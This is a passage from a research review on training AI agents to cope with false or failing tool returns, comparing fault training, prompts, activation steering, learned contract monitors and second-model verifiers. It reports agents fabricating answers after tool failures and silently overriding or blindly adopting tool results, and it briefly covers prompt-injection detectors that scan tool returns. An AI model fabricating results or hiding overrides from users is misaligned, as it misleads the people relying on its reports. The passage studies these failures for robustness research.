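| Schema drift | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Mean | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Clean training lowered mean accuracy by 4.8 points, so more than half of ToolRL-DR's 8.9-point advantage over clean training restores accuracy that the untuned model already had. The remaining 4.1 points are a gain over the untuned model, and most of that gain came from server errors, malformed responses and schema drift. Accuracy rose by half a point on timeouts and did not improve on rate limits.

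Zhou and colleagues found a clear statistical difference between ToolRL-DR and the clean-trained model. The gain over the untuned model is less certain. Its 95% margin of error would be about 3.9 points if all 1,194 attempts were independent, but they aren't, because each task appears six times.

Clean training also appears to have hurt recovery in other models. Two more ToolRL models, built on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 4.3 and 1.2 points below their untuned versions under run-time errors. SFT on ToolRL's clean examples lowered accuracy far more, to 2.1% for Qwen2.5-3B.

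Lv and colleagues saw a related decline with a silent fault, in which a tool returned an empty result without warning. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and another with GRPO, both on clean trajectories for map lookups and calculations. Both versions became worse at adapting to the fault as training went on. Varied training data may therefore help by preventing some of this loss, even if it teaches the model nothing about a particular fault.

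### What happens when training leaves out one category?

A more direct test of carry-over compares three models. One gets no altered examples, one gets altered examples of every category except the one in the test, and one gets all the categories. The share of the benefit that carries over is then

T = (held out − clean) / (included − clean)

where each term is a model's accuracy on the tested category. T is 0 if training on other categories doesn't help at all, and 1 if it helps as much as including the tested category.

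Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison for misleading tool names and descriptions. In a typical case, a competing tool has a name that suggests it is cheap, but its description lists a higher cost. Accuracy on 696 such cases was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on the other altered inputs and 30.3% when training included misleading tools. This gives

T = (23.0 − 18.8) / (30.3 − 18.8) ≈ 0.37

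so a little over a third of the benefit carried over. The 4.2-point gain has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.8 points. It doesn't merely undo earlier damage, since the untuned model scored 16.2%.

However, the categories were fairly similar. The training data that left out misleading tools still included other distracting tools, so the model had practised choosing between competing tools. All of these alterations come before the first call, so the result isn't direct evidence about faults in tool returns. Training on a category also doesn't guarantee improvement on it. Distracting tools lowered the clean-trained model's score by 14.3 points and ToolRL-DR's by 14.7, although ToolRL-DR had trained on them.

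Lv and colleagues provide a comparison that does involve tool returns. In PAFT, 30% of the SFT examples are altered, in one of three ways:

- **Changed instructions.** A return says that a tool or value is out of date and gives a replacement, and the example shows the corrected call.
- **Fatal errors.** A necessary tool fails with no alternative, and the example shows the agent declining to answer.
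- **Renamed tools.** The tools have new names and reworded documentation.

Lv and colleagues then trained separate versions on one kind of alteration each. They tested whether the agent followed a message redirecting it to another tool, and whether it declined to answer after a fatal error. The middle column shows how many points of accuracy the redirection cost compared with ordinary conditions:

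| Altered examples in training | Loss under redirection | Declined after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 0.2% |
| Changed instructions only | 3.2 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | 36.5 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | 34.2 | 2.1% |
| All three | 5.3 | 99.6% |

For redirection, T is 0.21 after training on fatal errors and 0.26 after training on renamed tools. For fatal errors, T is below 0.02 after training on either redirection or renamed tools. Agents that learned to work around a changed tool learned almost nothing about when to stop, probably because calling a replacement tool and declining to answer are different actions, and practising one gives the model little reason to do the other.

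These are announced faults, and the table covers only one model in a simple simulated environment. The main tests of PAFT also leave out empty returns, a silent fault that had troubled the clean-trained models, so they don't show whether training on announced faults helps with it.

### Why persistence need not help against silent faults

After a timeout, the message itself gives the agent a reason to call again, and the new return is often correct. With a silent fault, a repeated call succeeds only if the agent makes it, gets a correct value and then uses that value. The chance of recovery by retrying is therefore

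q × v × k

where q is the chance that the agent calls again, v is the chance that the new return is correct, and k is the chance that the agent then trusts it over the earlier one.

ToolRL-DR raised q from 68% to 80% after an error message. The $189 record comes with no error message, so the same training might not change q in that case. In the fabrications that *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports, the decisive mistake also came before any retry.

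If the price is wrong in the database, v is zero. If the second call returns $89, the agent has two conflicting prices and must decide which to believe. This problem doesn't arise after a timeout, because a timeout returns no price.

Agents without this training already call tools more often when the tools return false results. In their study of overreliance on tools, Yang and colleagues saw this most clearly with the code executor, where rerunning the same calculation could only confirm the error.

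*EchoSpec* found that giving agents a larger search budget or forcing them to take more turns did not by itself recover the true passage that the false copies had displaced, even when that passage was still available. The trained agents did better because they had learned what to search for next, such as an article that links the question to the answer. For the refund agent, the equivalent skill is opening the invoice instead of asking for the order record again.

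### How to test carry-over between silent faults

Research on models that answer from retrieved passages has long used faults that could test whether training carries over to unseen ones. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) paired each question with three kinds of bad passage: one related to the question but lacking the answer, one unrelated, and one in which a wrong name replaced the answer. The test used new questions but the same three kinds of passage. *RbFT* (2025) also uses noisy, irrelevant and counterfactual documents, and has a language model rewrite the counterfactual ones to support a wrong answer. Researchers could train a model on the noisy and irrelevant documents and test it on the counterfactual ones, which are the closest to a false price.

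For agents, Bench2Robust's injector already separates partial data, stale values and factual errors. A suitable experiment would train four copies of one model, with equal numbers of examples and updates, and test them all on factual errors:

| Faults in training | What its result on factual errors would show |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point for the comparison |
| Announced errors only | Whether practice with announced errors helps with silent faults |
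| Announced errors, partial data and stale values | Whether practice with some silent faults helps with a new one |
| All types, including factual errors | How much direct practice helps |

The measure should be the adoption rate. The formula for T still works when lower is better, because the signs cancel. The injector would need to return the same false value throughout the episode, so that an agent couldn't pass just by asking twice. If a correct invoice were available elsewhere, this would test whether the agent looks for independent evidence.

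The held-out fault should look different from the training faults but be detectable by the same kind of check. An agent trained on prices altered by 10% to 25% might learn only which prices look odd. If it learned instead to compare the order record with other evidence, it should also catch an old delivery address that conflicts with the customer's message. Zhou and colleagues list false data, stale data and calls that report success without changing anything as possible additions to their benchmark. They think false data could be added to a stored training set, while stale data would need live tools.

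A second experiment could hold out a whole tool from training. Yang and colleagues have faults for search, a sub-agent and a code executor, but they tested their trained models only on believable false search results. Their results for the 14 untrained models suggest that training on one tool may not carry over to another. Across those models, adoption rates for search and the code executor correlate at about 0.6, but the sub-agent's rates correlate at only about 0.2 with search and −0.1 with the code executor. With 14 models these correlations are rough, but they don't suggest a single habit of trusting tools that training on one tool would remove.

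Testing whether training carries over to new faults requires a method that works on the faults used in training. The best of Yang and colleagues' four recipes lowered adoption by less than five percentage points, leaving almost nothing to carry over. EchoSpec's training lowered a similar measure by about 30 points on Qwen2.5-7B. If a third of that effect carried over to a new fault type, roughly the share that did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the reduction would be 10 points. With 400 exposed episodes per model and adoption near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about seven points, so the test could detect a 10-point effect, though each model should be trained more than once.

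The test would also need correct returns and some undetectable faults, to show whether the agent had learned to tell false returns from true ones or had only become more likely to treat any return as false.

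## Does this training make agents distrust tools that work?

Suppose that 1% of the prices an order tool returns are false, and that an agent catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Over 1,000 returns, it raises 8 true alarms from the 10 false prices and about 50 false alarms from the 990 correct ones. Six in seven of its alarms are wrong. The same agent looks much better when faults are common:

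| Share of returns that are false | True alarms per 1,000 returns | False alarms per 1,000 returns | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 8% | 64 | 46 | 58% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

The 1% is an assumption, but the 8% is close to the rate one agent saw in training. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues silently corrupt 14% of returns in half of the rollouts and none in the other half, so about 14 of every 174 returns without an error message are false. At a 1% fault rate, an agent that catches 80% of false returns could flag only 0.8% of correct ones if half of its alarms are to be true.

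False alarms also add up over an episode. An agent that wrongly flags 5% of correct returns will do so at least once in 40% of episodes with ten returns (1 − 0.95^10). This effect can be large in prompt injection detectors, which are separate classifiers that scan tool returns for hidden instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested several of them on harmless tool returns. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the returns in one benchmark, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. It flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so testing it on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem. Other trained detectors flagged almost nothing, so training doesn't always cause a high false alarm rate.

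### When the fault rate changes after training

If half of tool returns are false in training but only 1% are false in deployment, the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 99 in deployment. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence multiplies both odds by the same factor, so an agent that kept its training odds would overestimate the odds of a fault by a factor of 99, whatever evidence it saw.

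With Bench2Robust's mixture, the same mistake would be smaller, at nearly nine-fold. But that training could also teach an agent to doubt prices after a timeout, because timeouts occur only in the rollouts with the injector on, where 19% of returns without an error message are false. In a real shop, a slow server may have nothing to do with whether a price is right.

Language models don't store a fault rate as a single number, and an agent might come to trust its tools more as they keep working. No published experiment seems to have tested whether fault-trained agents do this.

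### When a check is worth its cost

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the agent does next. Rejecting a correct price can spoil the refund, while looking up the invoice costs only a little time. A check pays when

p × H > c

where p is the probability that the return is false, H is the harm that the check would avoid, and c is the cost of the check.

Refunding $189 instead of $89 costs the shop $100. If an invoice lookup costs 10 cents (an invented figure), it is worth running whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.1%, so the agent should check every price even if only 1% are false. If the only available check is to hand the case to a person at a cost of $5, the threshold rises to 5%. The agent should then hand over cases with a flagged price, which has a 14% chance of being false, but not those with an unflagged price, which has a 0.2% chance.

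An agent that kept its odds from evenly split training would put the chance that an unflagged price is false at 17%, which is above the threshold, so it would wrongly hand over every case. Over 1,000 orders, that would cost $5,000 and save at most $1,000. Handing over only the flagged cases would cost about $290 and save $800.

The rule assumes the check finds the fault. If a check works only some of the time, H shrinks in proportion. The invoice lookup doesn't help if the invoice has the same wrong price. Checks can also be slow. When Tao and Yin had an agent do each task twice, the average time on runs with fault injection rose from 16.9 to 35.9 seconds.

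### Clean tasks before and after training

If training made agents reject many correct returns, they should do worse on tasks where every tool works. Three projects tested this. The figures for NoisyAgent, the method from *Learning to Act under Noise*, are averages over its six domains:

| Method and model | Untrained | Trained on clean data | Trained with faults or altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
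| NoisyAgent, Qwen3-8B | 19.3% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| NoisyAgent, Qwen3-32B | 28.7% | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| Bench2Robust, Qwen3-4B | 64.3% | not reported | 64.5% |
| Bench2Robust, Qwen3-4B with memory | 65.3% | not reported | 63.9% |
| Bench2Robust, Qwen3-8B | 58.3% | not reported | 56.8% |
| Bench2Robust, Qwen3-8B with memory | 57.2% | not reported | 59.4% |
| ToolRL-DR, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |

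NoisyAgent provides the best evidence that fault training needn't hurt clean performance, because Chen and colleagues compared it with three versions trained by reinforcement learning without noise. The table shows the closest of these, GSPO. NoisyAgent beat all three in every domain at both model sizes, by 0.5 to 2 points over the best of them. Each margin is small, but twelve small gains would be hard to explain if the training had seriously reduced trust in working tools.

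The main comparison in Bench2Robust is between the untrained agent without the run-time memory (64.3%) and the trained agent with it (63.9%). Based on variation across five test runs, the 95% interval for that change is roughly −1.8 to +1.0 points on these tasks. The 8B results move in opposite directions with and without the memory, which is consistent with random variation. However, each model was trained only once, so these figures don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

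Bench2Robust doesn't report results for a version trained equally long with the injector off, and this omission matters more. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised NoisyAgent's 8B model by 9 points, so practice on shop tasks might have been expected to raise Bench2Robust's clean score too, but it stayed the same. The agent may have become better at the tasks but also more suspicious of its tools, so that the two effects cancelled out. More likely, the 4B model had little room to improve, since before training it already scored about as well on clean shop tasks as the far larger Qwen3-235B. Results for the version trained without injected faults would help distinguish these explanations.

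Zhou and colleagues found no detectable difference between ToolRL-DR and clean training. A version trained on an even mixture of clean and altered examples scored 65.8%. With 199 test tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the test could have missed a loss of several points. It also provides little evidence about trust in tool returns, because the training data contained no false returns and the clean test scores the model's tool call, not how the model uses the result.

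Other training recipes lowered clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues found a drop with distillation and some of their SFT runs, and perhaps a slight one with DPO.

### Keeping enough clean practice

NoisyAgent and Bench2Robust both keep at least half of their rollouts clean, which may be why their agents still do well when tools work. When trained with noise in every rollout, NoisyAgent's 8B model scored 14.75% on clean delivery tasks, compared with 21.25% when trained without noise and 22.25% with the full method. The drop may come from a shortage of successful rollouts rather than from distrust of tools.

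A similar limit appears in a simpler setting. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) fine-tuned a small 10-layer model on corrupted sequences and then tested it on clean ones. Its clean accuracy was 0.997 after training at a corruption rate of 50%, 0.922 at 70% and 0.600 at 90%. Training at 90% also improved robustness less than training at 50%. The experiment used damaged inputs rather than plausible but false tool returns, so the figures don't set a safe fault rate for agents.

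*When History Lies* (2026) comes closer to tool use. It trained models on conversations whose earlier turns contained misleading information, then tested them on the original, clean conversations as well. The main score combines how often a model makes a complete tool call when it needs one with how often it makes no call when it doesn't. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.908 on the misleading histories and 0.909 on the clean ones. A model that had learned to ignore its history would probably have done worse on the clean set. But this comparison doesn't include a model trained on clean histories, so it can't show whether that training would have given a higher score.

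### What a clean pass rate can hide

Clean pass rates leave out the cost of needless checks and warnings.

In Bench2Robust, the cost of a clean task rose mainly because of the memory:

| Qwen3-4B on clean shop tasks | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88,000 | 11.9 |
| Untrained, with memory | 103,000 | 12.2 |
| Trained, with memory | 105,000 | 12.3 |

In a single test run, the memory added 15,000 tokens and training added another 2,000. Much of the 15,000 may not reflect any change in behaviour. It comes to about 1,200 tokens per step, which could be just the memory text if the count includes the prompt each time the model reads it. The number of steps hardly changed, so the trained agent didn't double-check every tool result. Chen and colleagues give no token count for the trained agent without the memory.

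NoisyAgent's costs changed in a different way. These are the averages for the 8B model on clean retail tasks:

| Model | Tool calls | Tokens written to the customer | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.1 | 1,931 | 7,091 |
| GSPO, trained without noise | 7.4 | 1,982 | 7,265 |
| NoisyAgent | 6.7 | 3,923 | 7,534 |

The lower number of calls is evidence that the agents don't often recheck tools that work. Chen and colleagues think the longer messages are more explicit and so reduce the need for further calls. That may be right, since the training also included vague and inconsistent customers, and it helps to spell things out for them. But the extra text could also include needless remarks such as "this price may be out of date", and nobody has counted those.

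Counting such remarks would still miss some distrust. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes silent overrides, in which a calculator returns 29 instead of 30 and the model carries on with 30, without calling the tool again or mentioning the error. This override is helpful, but a model could also distrust a working calculator and silently replace a correct 30 with its own 29. A full measure therefore has to compare the value the agent used with the value the tool returned.

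### Direct measurements of false distrust

The clearest figures come from agents without fault training. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems with calculation tools. Each model attempted every problem with working tools and again with at most one corrupted tool result. The paper compared four set-ups: no checking step, a forced reflection after the first answer, an optional review by a fresh copy of the model, and an optional check by a different mathematical method.

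In the forced reflection, the agent had to reconsider its reasoning and tool use before submitting again, and it could formally challenge a result that looked inconsistent. With working tools, the results were:

| Set-up | Haiku 4.5: correct results flagged as wrong | Sonnet 5: correct results flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forced reflection | 3.2% (1 of 31 runs) | 3.2% (1 of 31 runs) |
| Optional review by a fresh copy | 0% (0 of 31) | 0% (0 of 31) |
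| Optional check by another method | 0% (0 of 31) | 0% (0 of 31) |

Neither false flag led to a wrong final answer, and the benefit of reflection far outweighed them. When results were corrupted, reflection raised Haiku's accuracy from 72.4% to 100% and Sonnet's from 81.5% to 100%, although some of the gain came from repeating a call that then returned the correct value.

The sample is too small to establish that false flags are rare. One false flag in 31 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 17%, and none in 31 with a rate of up to 11%. Even a rate of 3.2% would matter when faults are rare. If each run involved one tool result and 1% of results were false, 1,000 runs would produce about 32 false flags and at most 10 correct ones. The problems were also easy enough that an agent could confirm a correct result by working out the answer itself, which it can't do with the price of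 headphones.

Kraishan found a far higher false alarm rate, 26.8%, in untrained agents, but counted any sign that the agent saw a problem, while Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi counted only results that the agent flagged as wrong. Some of the problems in Kraishan's trials may also have been real, because the simulated environments themselves produce authentication and balance errors. The false distrust rate evidently depends heavily on the task and on what counts as distrust.

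Distrust of working tools can also reduce accuracy in models that never trained on faults. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems with a code executor. In one example, the executor returned the correct answer, 17, but the model followed its own reasoning and answered 18. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every combination of the four models and four problem sets. An agent that already overrules correct results could lose more accuracy if fault training made it more confident in its own reasoning.

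### A return that contradicts the model's memory

Running *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) before and after fault training would show whether agents had become less willing to accept surprising but correct tool results. The benchmark has 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate in which a tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers, and the model is supposed to use the returned value. Seventeen of the 19 models tested called the tool and then ignored its result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 11.2% and Llama-3.1-8B in 30.4%. The comparison would also need to count how often agents skip the tool altogether, since an agent that distrusts a tool may stop calling it.

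The test also exposes a conflict between two aims. In Yang and colleagues' search test, the model should reject a tool result that contradicts its knowledge, but in Soni's tasks it should accept one that contradicts what it has probably memorized. If nothing else in the episode distinguishes the two cases, training an agent to do better on one will make it worse on the other.

The kind of fact can help distinguish a false return from a correct but surprising one. The first animal to orbit the Earth will always be Laika, so a search result that names another animal deserves suspicion. A share price changes every day, so the model should prefer the tool's figure to the one it remembers. Fault training would have to include both false returns and correct ones that look surprising. Correct returns in clean rollouts mostly match what the model expects, so they give it little practice in accepting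 surprises.

### Is the cost low, or has nobody measured it?

These results may mean that fault training reduces agents' trust in working tools only slightly, as long as enough of the practice is free of faults. The loss of trust could also be larger than the published tests can reveal. A rough calculation shows how much these two interpretations still differ.

In the worst case in Bench2Robust's interval, the clean pass rate falls 1.8 points from 64.3%, which means the agent would fail about 2.8% of the tasks it used to pass. With ten returns per task, the agent could be wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of correct returns if every false flag ruined a task, but 14% if it usually checked and carried on, so that only one false flag in 50 ruined a task. The clean pass rate therefore nearly rules out frequent distrust that leads to wrong actions, but it allows a great deal of distrust that leads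 only to extra checks or warnings. The step counts limit how many extra checks the agent could be making, but no published result limits the number of warnings.

Less encouragingly, the training may cause little distrust of working tools because agents haven't learned to doubt plausible returns. Bench2Robust improved results much more for announced errors than for silent faults, and ToolRL-DR never trained on false returns. Their clean scores may therefore reflect learning to retry more than learning to doubt. Prompting an agent to be sceptical also has drawbacks, which are easier to see because the prompt can change while the model stays the same.

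The best counterexample is EchoSpec, whose training halved deference to false search results and also raised clean accuracy. Its agents learned to search further, which helps even when the first result is true. Agents can therefore plausibly learn to resist silent faults without losing trust in working tools, at least when a second source is available. How much trust, if any, agents lose when they have to rely on their own memory is unknown. Researchers who have already trained such agents could start measuring this without new training runs by counting, in the transcripts of their clean tests, how often the agent questioned, rechecked or replaced a correct return.

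## Do prompts and run-time checks work as well as training?

Developers can also deal with false tool returns without changing the model's weights, by changing what the model reads or checking what its tools send back. For false search results, a short instruction in the prompt did about as well as the training recipes Yang and colleagues tried. The best of those recipes, DPO, lowered adoption by less than five points.

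### Three instructions about conflicting evidence

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" tells the model to check the claim its answer depends on against what it already knows. "Verify" tells it, when a result conflicts with its knowledge or the task, to look for independent evidence with a substantially different query. "Disclose" tells it to give the user both claims and explain which one it used. The mean results, in percent, were:

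| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, clean accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, clean accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code executor, clean accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

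The search figures somewhat overstate the benefit. On questions where the false answer reached the agent both with and without the instruction, adoption of that answer fell by 5.3 points with "compare", 4.0 with "verify" and 2.9 with "disclose".

The cost of "compare" in search fell almost entirely on Qwen3-30B, whose clean accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. With this instruction, the false answer reached the model on 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 378 per run without it. If the model searched properly on only 204/378 = 54% of questions and answered the rest from memory, where it is right 42.3% of the time, its clean accuracy would be about

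0.54 × 90.7 + 0.46 × 42.3 ≈ 68%

This is close to the observed figure, so the model had probably stopped searching on many questions, as Gemma-4-12B seems to have done after distillation.

"Verify" did not lower clean accuracy. It probably worked by leading models to give more weight to what they already knew. It can't have worked by finding the truth, since every further search in this test returned the same false answer. With the code executor, adoption of false results fell from 21.6% to 8.0% on addition but only from 66.6% to 58.7% on logarithms. For papers published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, adoption of false claims from the sub-agent didn't fall at all.

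Three models received both the instructions and the training. The table shows the change in adoption of false search results, in points:

| Model | DPO | Verify | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | −4.8 | −6.2 | −8.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.4 | −11.3 | −11.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The large effects on GPT-OSS-20B could partly come from differences between evaluation runs. With "verify", the model adopted 69.2% of the false answers, about the same as the untrained model did in the runs used to judge the training. Across the other five models, "verify" lowered adoption by an average of 2.5 percentage points. At this scale of training, neither the prompt nor DPO has much effect, but the prompt looks about as good and uses far fewer resources.

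The best instruction also depends on the model. With the code executor, "verify" cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption from 60.4% to 31.3%, while "compare" lowered it only to 53.3%. "Compare" worked better for GPT-5.4-mini, cutting adoption from 48.8% to 23.7%, compared with 41.3% under "verify".

### Labels and steering

A tool's provider could tell the agent how far to trust a result. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told the models to consider the labels. Mean adoption of the false results was 70.3% when the label said "low", 74.9% when it said "high", and 71.5% when it gave a score of 0.10. Without that instruction, the labels had no clear effect.

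The experiment labelled only false results, so it can't show whether a "low" label would also make agents reject correct ones. A label also depends on someone already knowing that the source is unreliable. A shop that hasn't noticed the wrong price in its database would have no reason to label the order record "low".

Activation steering instead changes the numbers a model computes while it writes. Yang and colleagues' probes had shown that activations differ between false and correct returns from the code executor. To use this difference, they measured its average direction on 200 problems and added a shift along it on 100 others:

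h′ = h + α·g·u

Here h is the vector of activations, u is the direction from correct to false returns, g is the average gap between the two along that direction, and α is the strength. The results for Qwen3-30B were:

| Strength α | Adoption | Right answers, false returns | Right answers, correct returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 18% | 99% |
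| 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |

The mild setting helped, but it added only six right answers in 100 problems. At the strongest setting, adoption and right answers both nearly disappeared, and 38% of the runs with false returns ended without a usable answer. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that at α = 1 the shift moves the activations for a correct return to about where those for a false one would normally be, so the model may treat every return as false. A large shift could also disrupt the model's writing.

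Steering helped the other two models less. On Gemma-4-31B, the mild setting lowered the share of right answers when returns were false from 17% to 7%, while a shift in the opposite direction (α = −0.5) raised it to 36%. The direction evidently doesn't correspond to useful doubt in every model. Applying the shift only when a probe classifies a return as false might leave the correct ones unaffected, but Yang and colleagues applied it to all returns.

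### Checking returns with a program

A program can also check what a tool returns before the model relies on it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) learns rules for this, called contracts, from records of tools working normally. For a shop, the rules might be that a price is above zero, that an order's status is one of a known set, and that the payment equals the sum of the item prices. The program accepts a rule only if it holds in every example and there are enough examples, such as at least three values for "always above zero" or at least four for a linear relation between two fields. From 400 fault-free workflows, it learned 15,041 rules in under two seconds without calling a language model.

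When a tool's return breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on unchanged and attaches a note, called a receipt, that names the broken rule and lists other tools that might supply the information. The agent can ignore the receipt. An incorrect price of $189 would still be positive and correctly formatted, so the monitor would catch it only if it conflicted with something else in the record, such as a payment total of $89.

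Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tool failures. Across four models, the monitor raised task completion under silent faults from 10.9% to 28.1%. The prompts with and without the monitor both included an instruction to consider whether returned data made sense, so this gain was in addition to any effect of that general warning. Two of the models still needed the monitor when given a larger reasoning budget.

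On simulated shop tasks, the monitor's benefit depended on the fault. When the order status was invalid, the monitor raised one model's completions from 6 to 20 out of 50. When the payment didn't match the item prices, the same model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the monitor.

The list of alternative tools mattered most. When Panthi and Abdelfattah put a warning on every return but left out the list, the agent did no better than with no warning. Restoring the list added 11.4 points. Similarly, a list of substitute tools provided a large part of the benefit of the run-time memory that Chen and colleagues tested in Bench2Robust. A warning seems to help little unless the agent also knows what to do next.

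### How many false returns the rules catch

In a test on ToolMaze's own faults, the monitor's rules caught 79.6% of false returns and flagged 1.39% of correct ones. Those faults may suit the rules unusually well, so Panthi and Abdelfattah ran a harder test with faults based on published incidents. The person who designed these faults had not seen the types of rule, and the monitor caught about 46%.

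For one of the two models tested, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values (83%), but only 6 of 27 hidden inside plausible text (22%). It detected every case in which a failed command produced an empty result, but none of the eight cases of truncated text. Task completion didn't improve, though about two thirds of tasks passed without the monitor. In runs without the monitor where the researchers could trace the false value, it appeared in a later tool call or the final answer about one time in five. Most of the runs where it spread this way still passed, so task completion is a poor measure of whether false information spread.

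With no faults injected, the monitor flagged 0.80% of recorded responses from 427 public tools. Some flags were real problems, such as an error message inside a response marked successful, but many may have been harmless format changes.

If 1% of tool returns are false, there would be about 14 false alarms per 1,000 returns, alongside about 8 true alarms at the more favourable detection rate or 5 at 46% detection. False alarms matter less when the agent can ignore them, but they can still do harm. In 114 fault-free comparisons, adding the monitor turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures.

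Panthi and Abdelfattah estimate how common faulty tasks must be for the monitor to be worthwhile. In the worst case within their 95% intervals, it adds 11.25 points on faulty tasks and costs 5.26 on fault-free ones. If π is the share of tasks with a fault, it helps overall when

π × 11.25 > (1 − π) × 5.26

which means when π is above about 32%. At their central estimates, the cost on fault-free tasks is zero and the monitor helps at any fault rate.

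A second language model can do the checking instead. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports that methods without a verifier passed on silent failures 13.2% to 17.6% of the time, and that adding a verifier cut this to zero for the fault types tested. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that having a second model check the agent against structured tool outputs increased correct recoveries and reduced fabrication.

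The benefit of a second model probably depends on what it checks. Panthi and Abdelfattah tried one that reviewed the agent's tool calls before they ran, so it couldn't see a false return. It produced no clear gain and added 498% to the cost, compared with 7% for the receipts.

### When a second attempt helps

The simplest run-time measure is to retry the task. In a test from Tao and Yin's benchmark ToxicBench that injected only one fault per task, retrying was enough for a perfect score. An agent told to verify its first answer scored 90%, and one that also had a checklist of common errors scored 97%. The 90% may be too low, because on a sample of 20 tasks the automatic scorer marked only 80% of the verifying agent's answers correct, while human graders marked them all correct. Even so, the results don't show that telling an agent to check its answer works better than an ordinary retry.

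Tao and Yin then controlled what the second attempt would find. They used 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire, and ran each second attempt twice. Before answering, the agent received a fresh result for the same calculation:

| Second attempt | Right answers when the fresh result was correct | Right answers when it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
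| Review the first answer | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

When the fresh result was false, agents could still have found the true value. They could have checked a false average by asking for the sum and the count or by reading the original rows, none of which the researchers had altered. No agent did, although the prompt included a warning that tool outputs might be inaccurate.

This is a gap that training might fill, since EchoSpec's trained agents did learn to look for evidence elsewhere.

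### Deciding when to trust a correct tool

Run-time measures can also address the opposite mistake. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu and colleagues propose Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration for models that ignore correct results from a code executor. It measures how confident the model was when it wrote the code:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

where p_i is the highest probability the model gave to any candidate for token i. If C is at least 0.96, the method inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or reasoning. In a 20-token program, 19 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.5 give C ≈ 0.957, so one very uncertain token is enough to prompt a rethink. In a 100-token program, the same uncertain token would leave C at about 0.98.

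Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight models that had been trained with reinforcement learning to use code. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, and the models ignored fewer correct results. The method also reduced the average amount of text by 5% to 11% in the four models where they measured it.

They didn't inject false results, but judging by its formula, the method would probably handle them badly. C depends only on the code, so it is the same whether the executor returns the correct 17 or a corrupted 18. A model that writes simple, correct code with high confidence would be told to believe either number. The method could therefore increase adoption of false results like those in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test.

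### Which faults each measure can reach

| Measure | Faults it can help with | Main gap | Tested together with fault training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify | Values that clash with the model's knowledge or the task | Believable values on unfamiliar subjects | No |
| Reliability label | Faults in sources already known to be unreliable | Faults that nobody has noticed | No |
| Activation steering | Some false numbers from a code executor | Other tools, which remain untested | No |
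| Learned contracts | Missing fields, impossible values and broken sums | Plausible text, and values that fit every rule | No |
| Starting again | Faults that clear | Faults that persist | No |
| Trust calibration | None directly, since it targets ignored correct results | False results from sound code | No |
| Run-time memory in Bench2Robust | Mostly announced errors | Altered values | Yes |

PALADIN combines fault training with retrieval, which too responds to visible errors. No published experiment seems to have given a fault-trained agent a monitor for silent faults. A suitable test would compare four versions of one agent on the same false returns, one with fault training only, one with receipts only, one with both and one with neither.

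The order in which developers add training and the monitor could matter. If an agent trains with the monitor switched on, it may learn to trust any return without a receipt, just as an agent trained on announced errors may learn to trust any return without an error message. At the detection rate in the incident test, more than half of the false returns would arrive without a receipt. Training would therefore need to include false returns that the monitor misses, such as a wrong price that fits every rule but conflicts with the customer's message.
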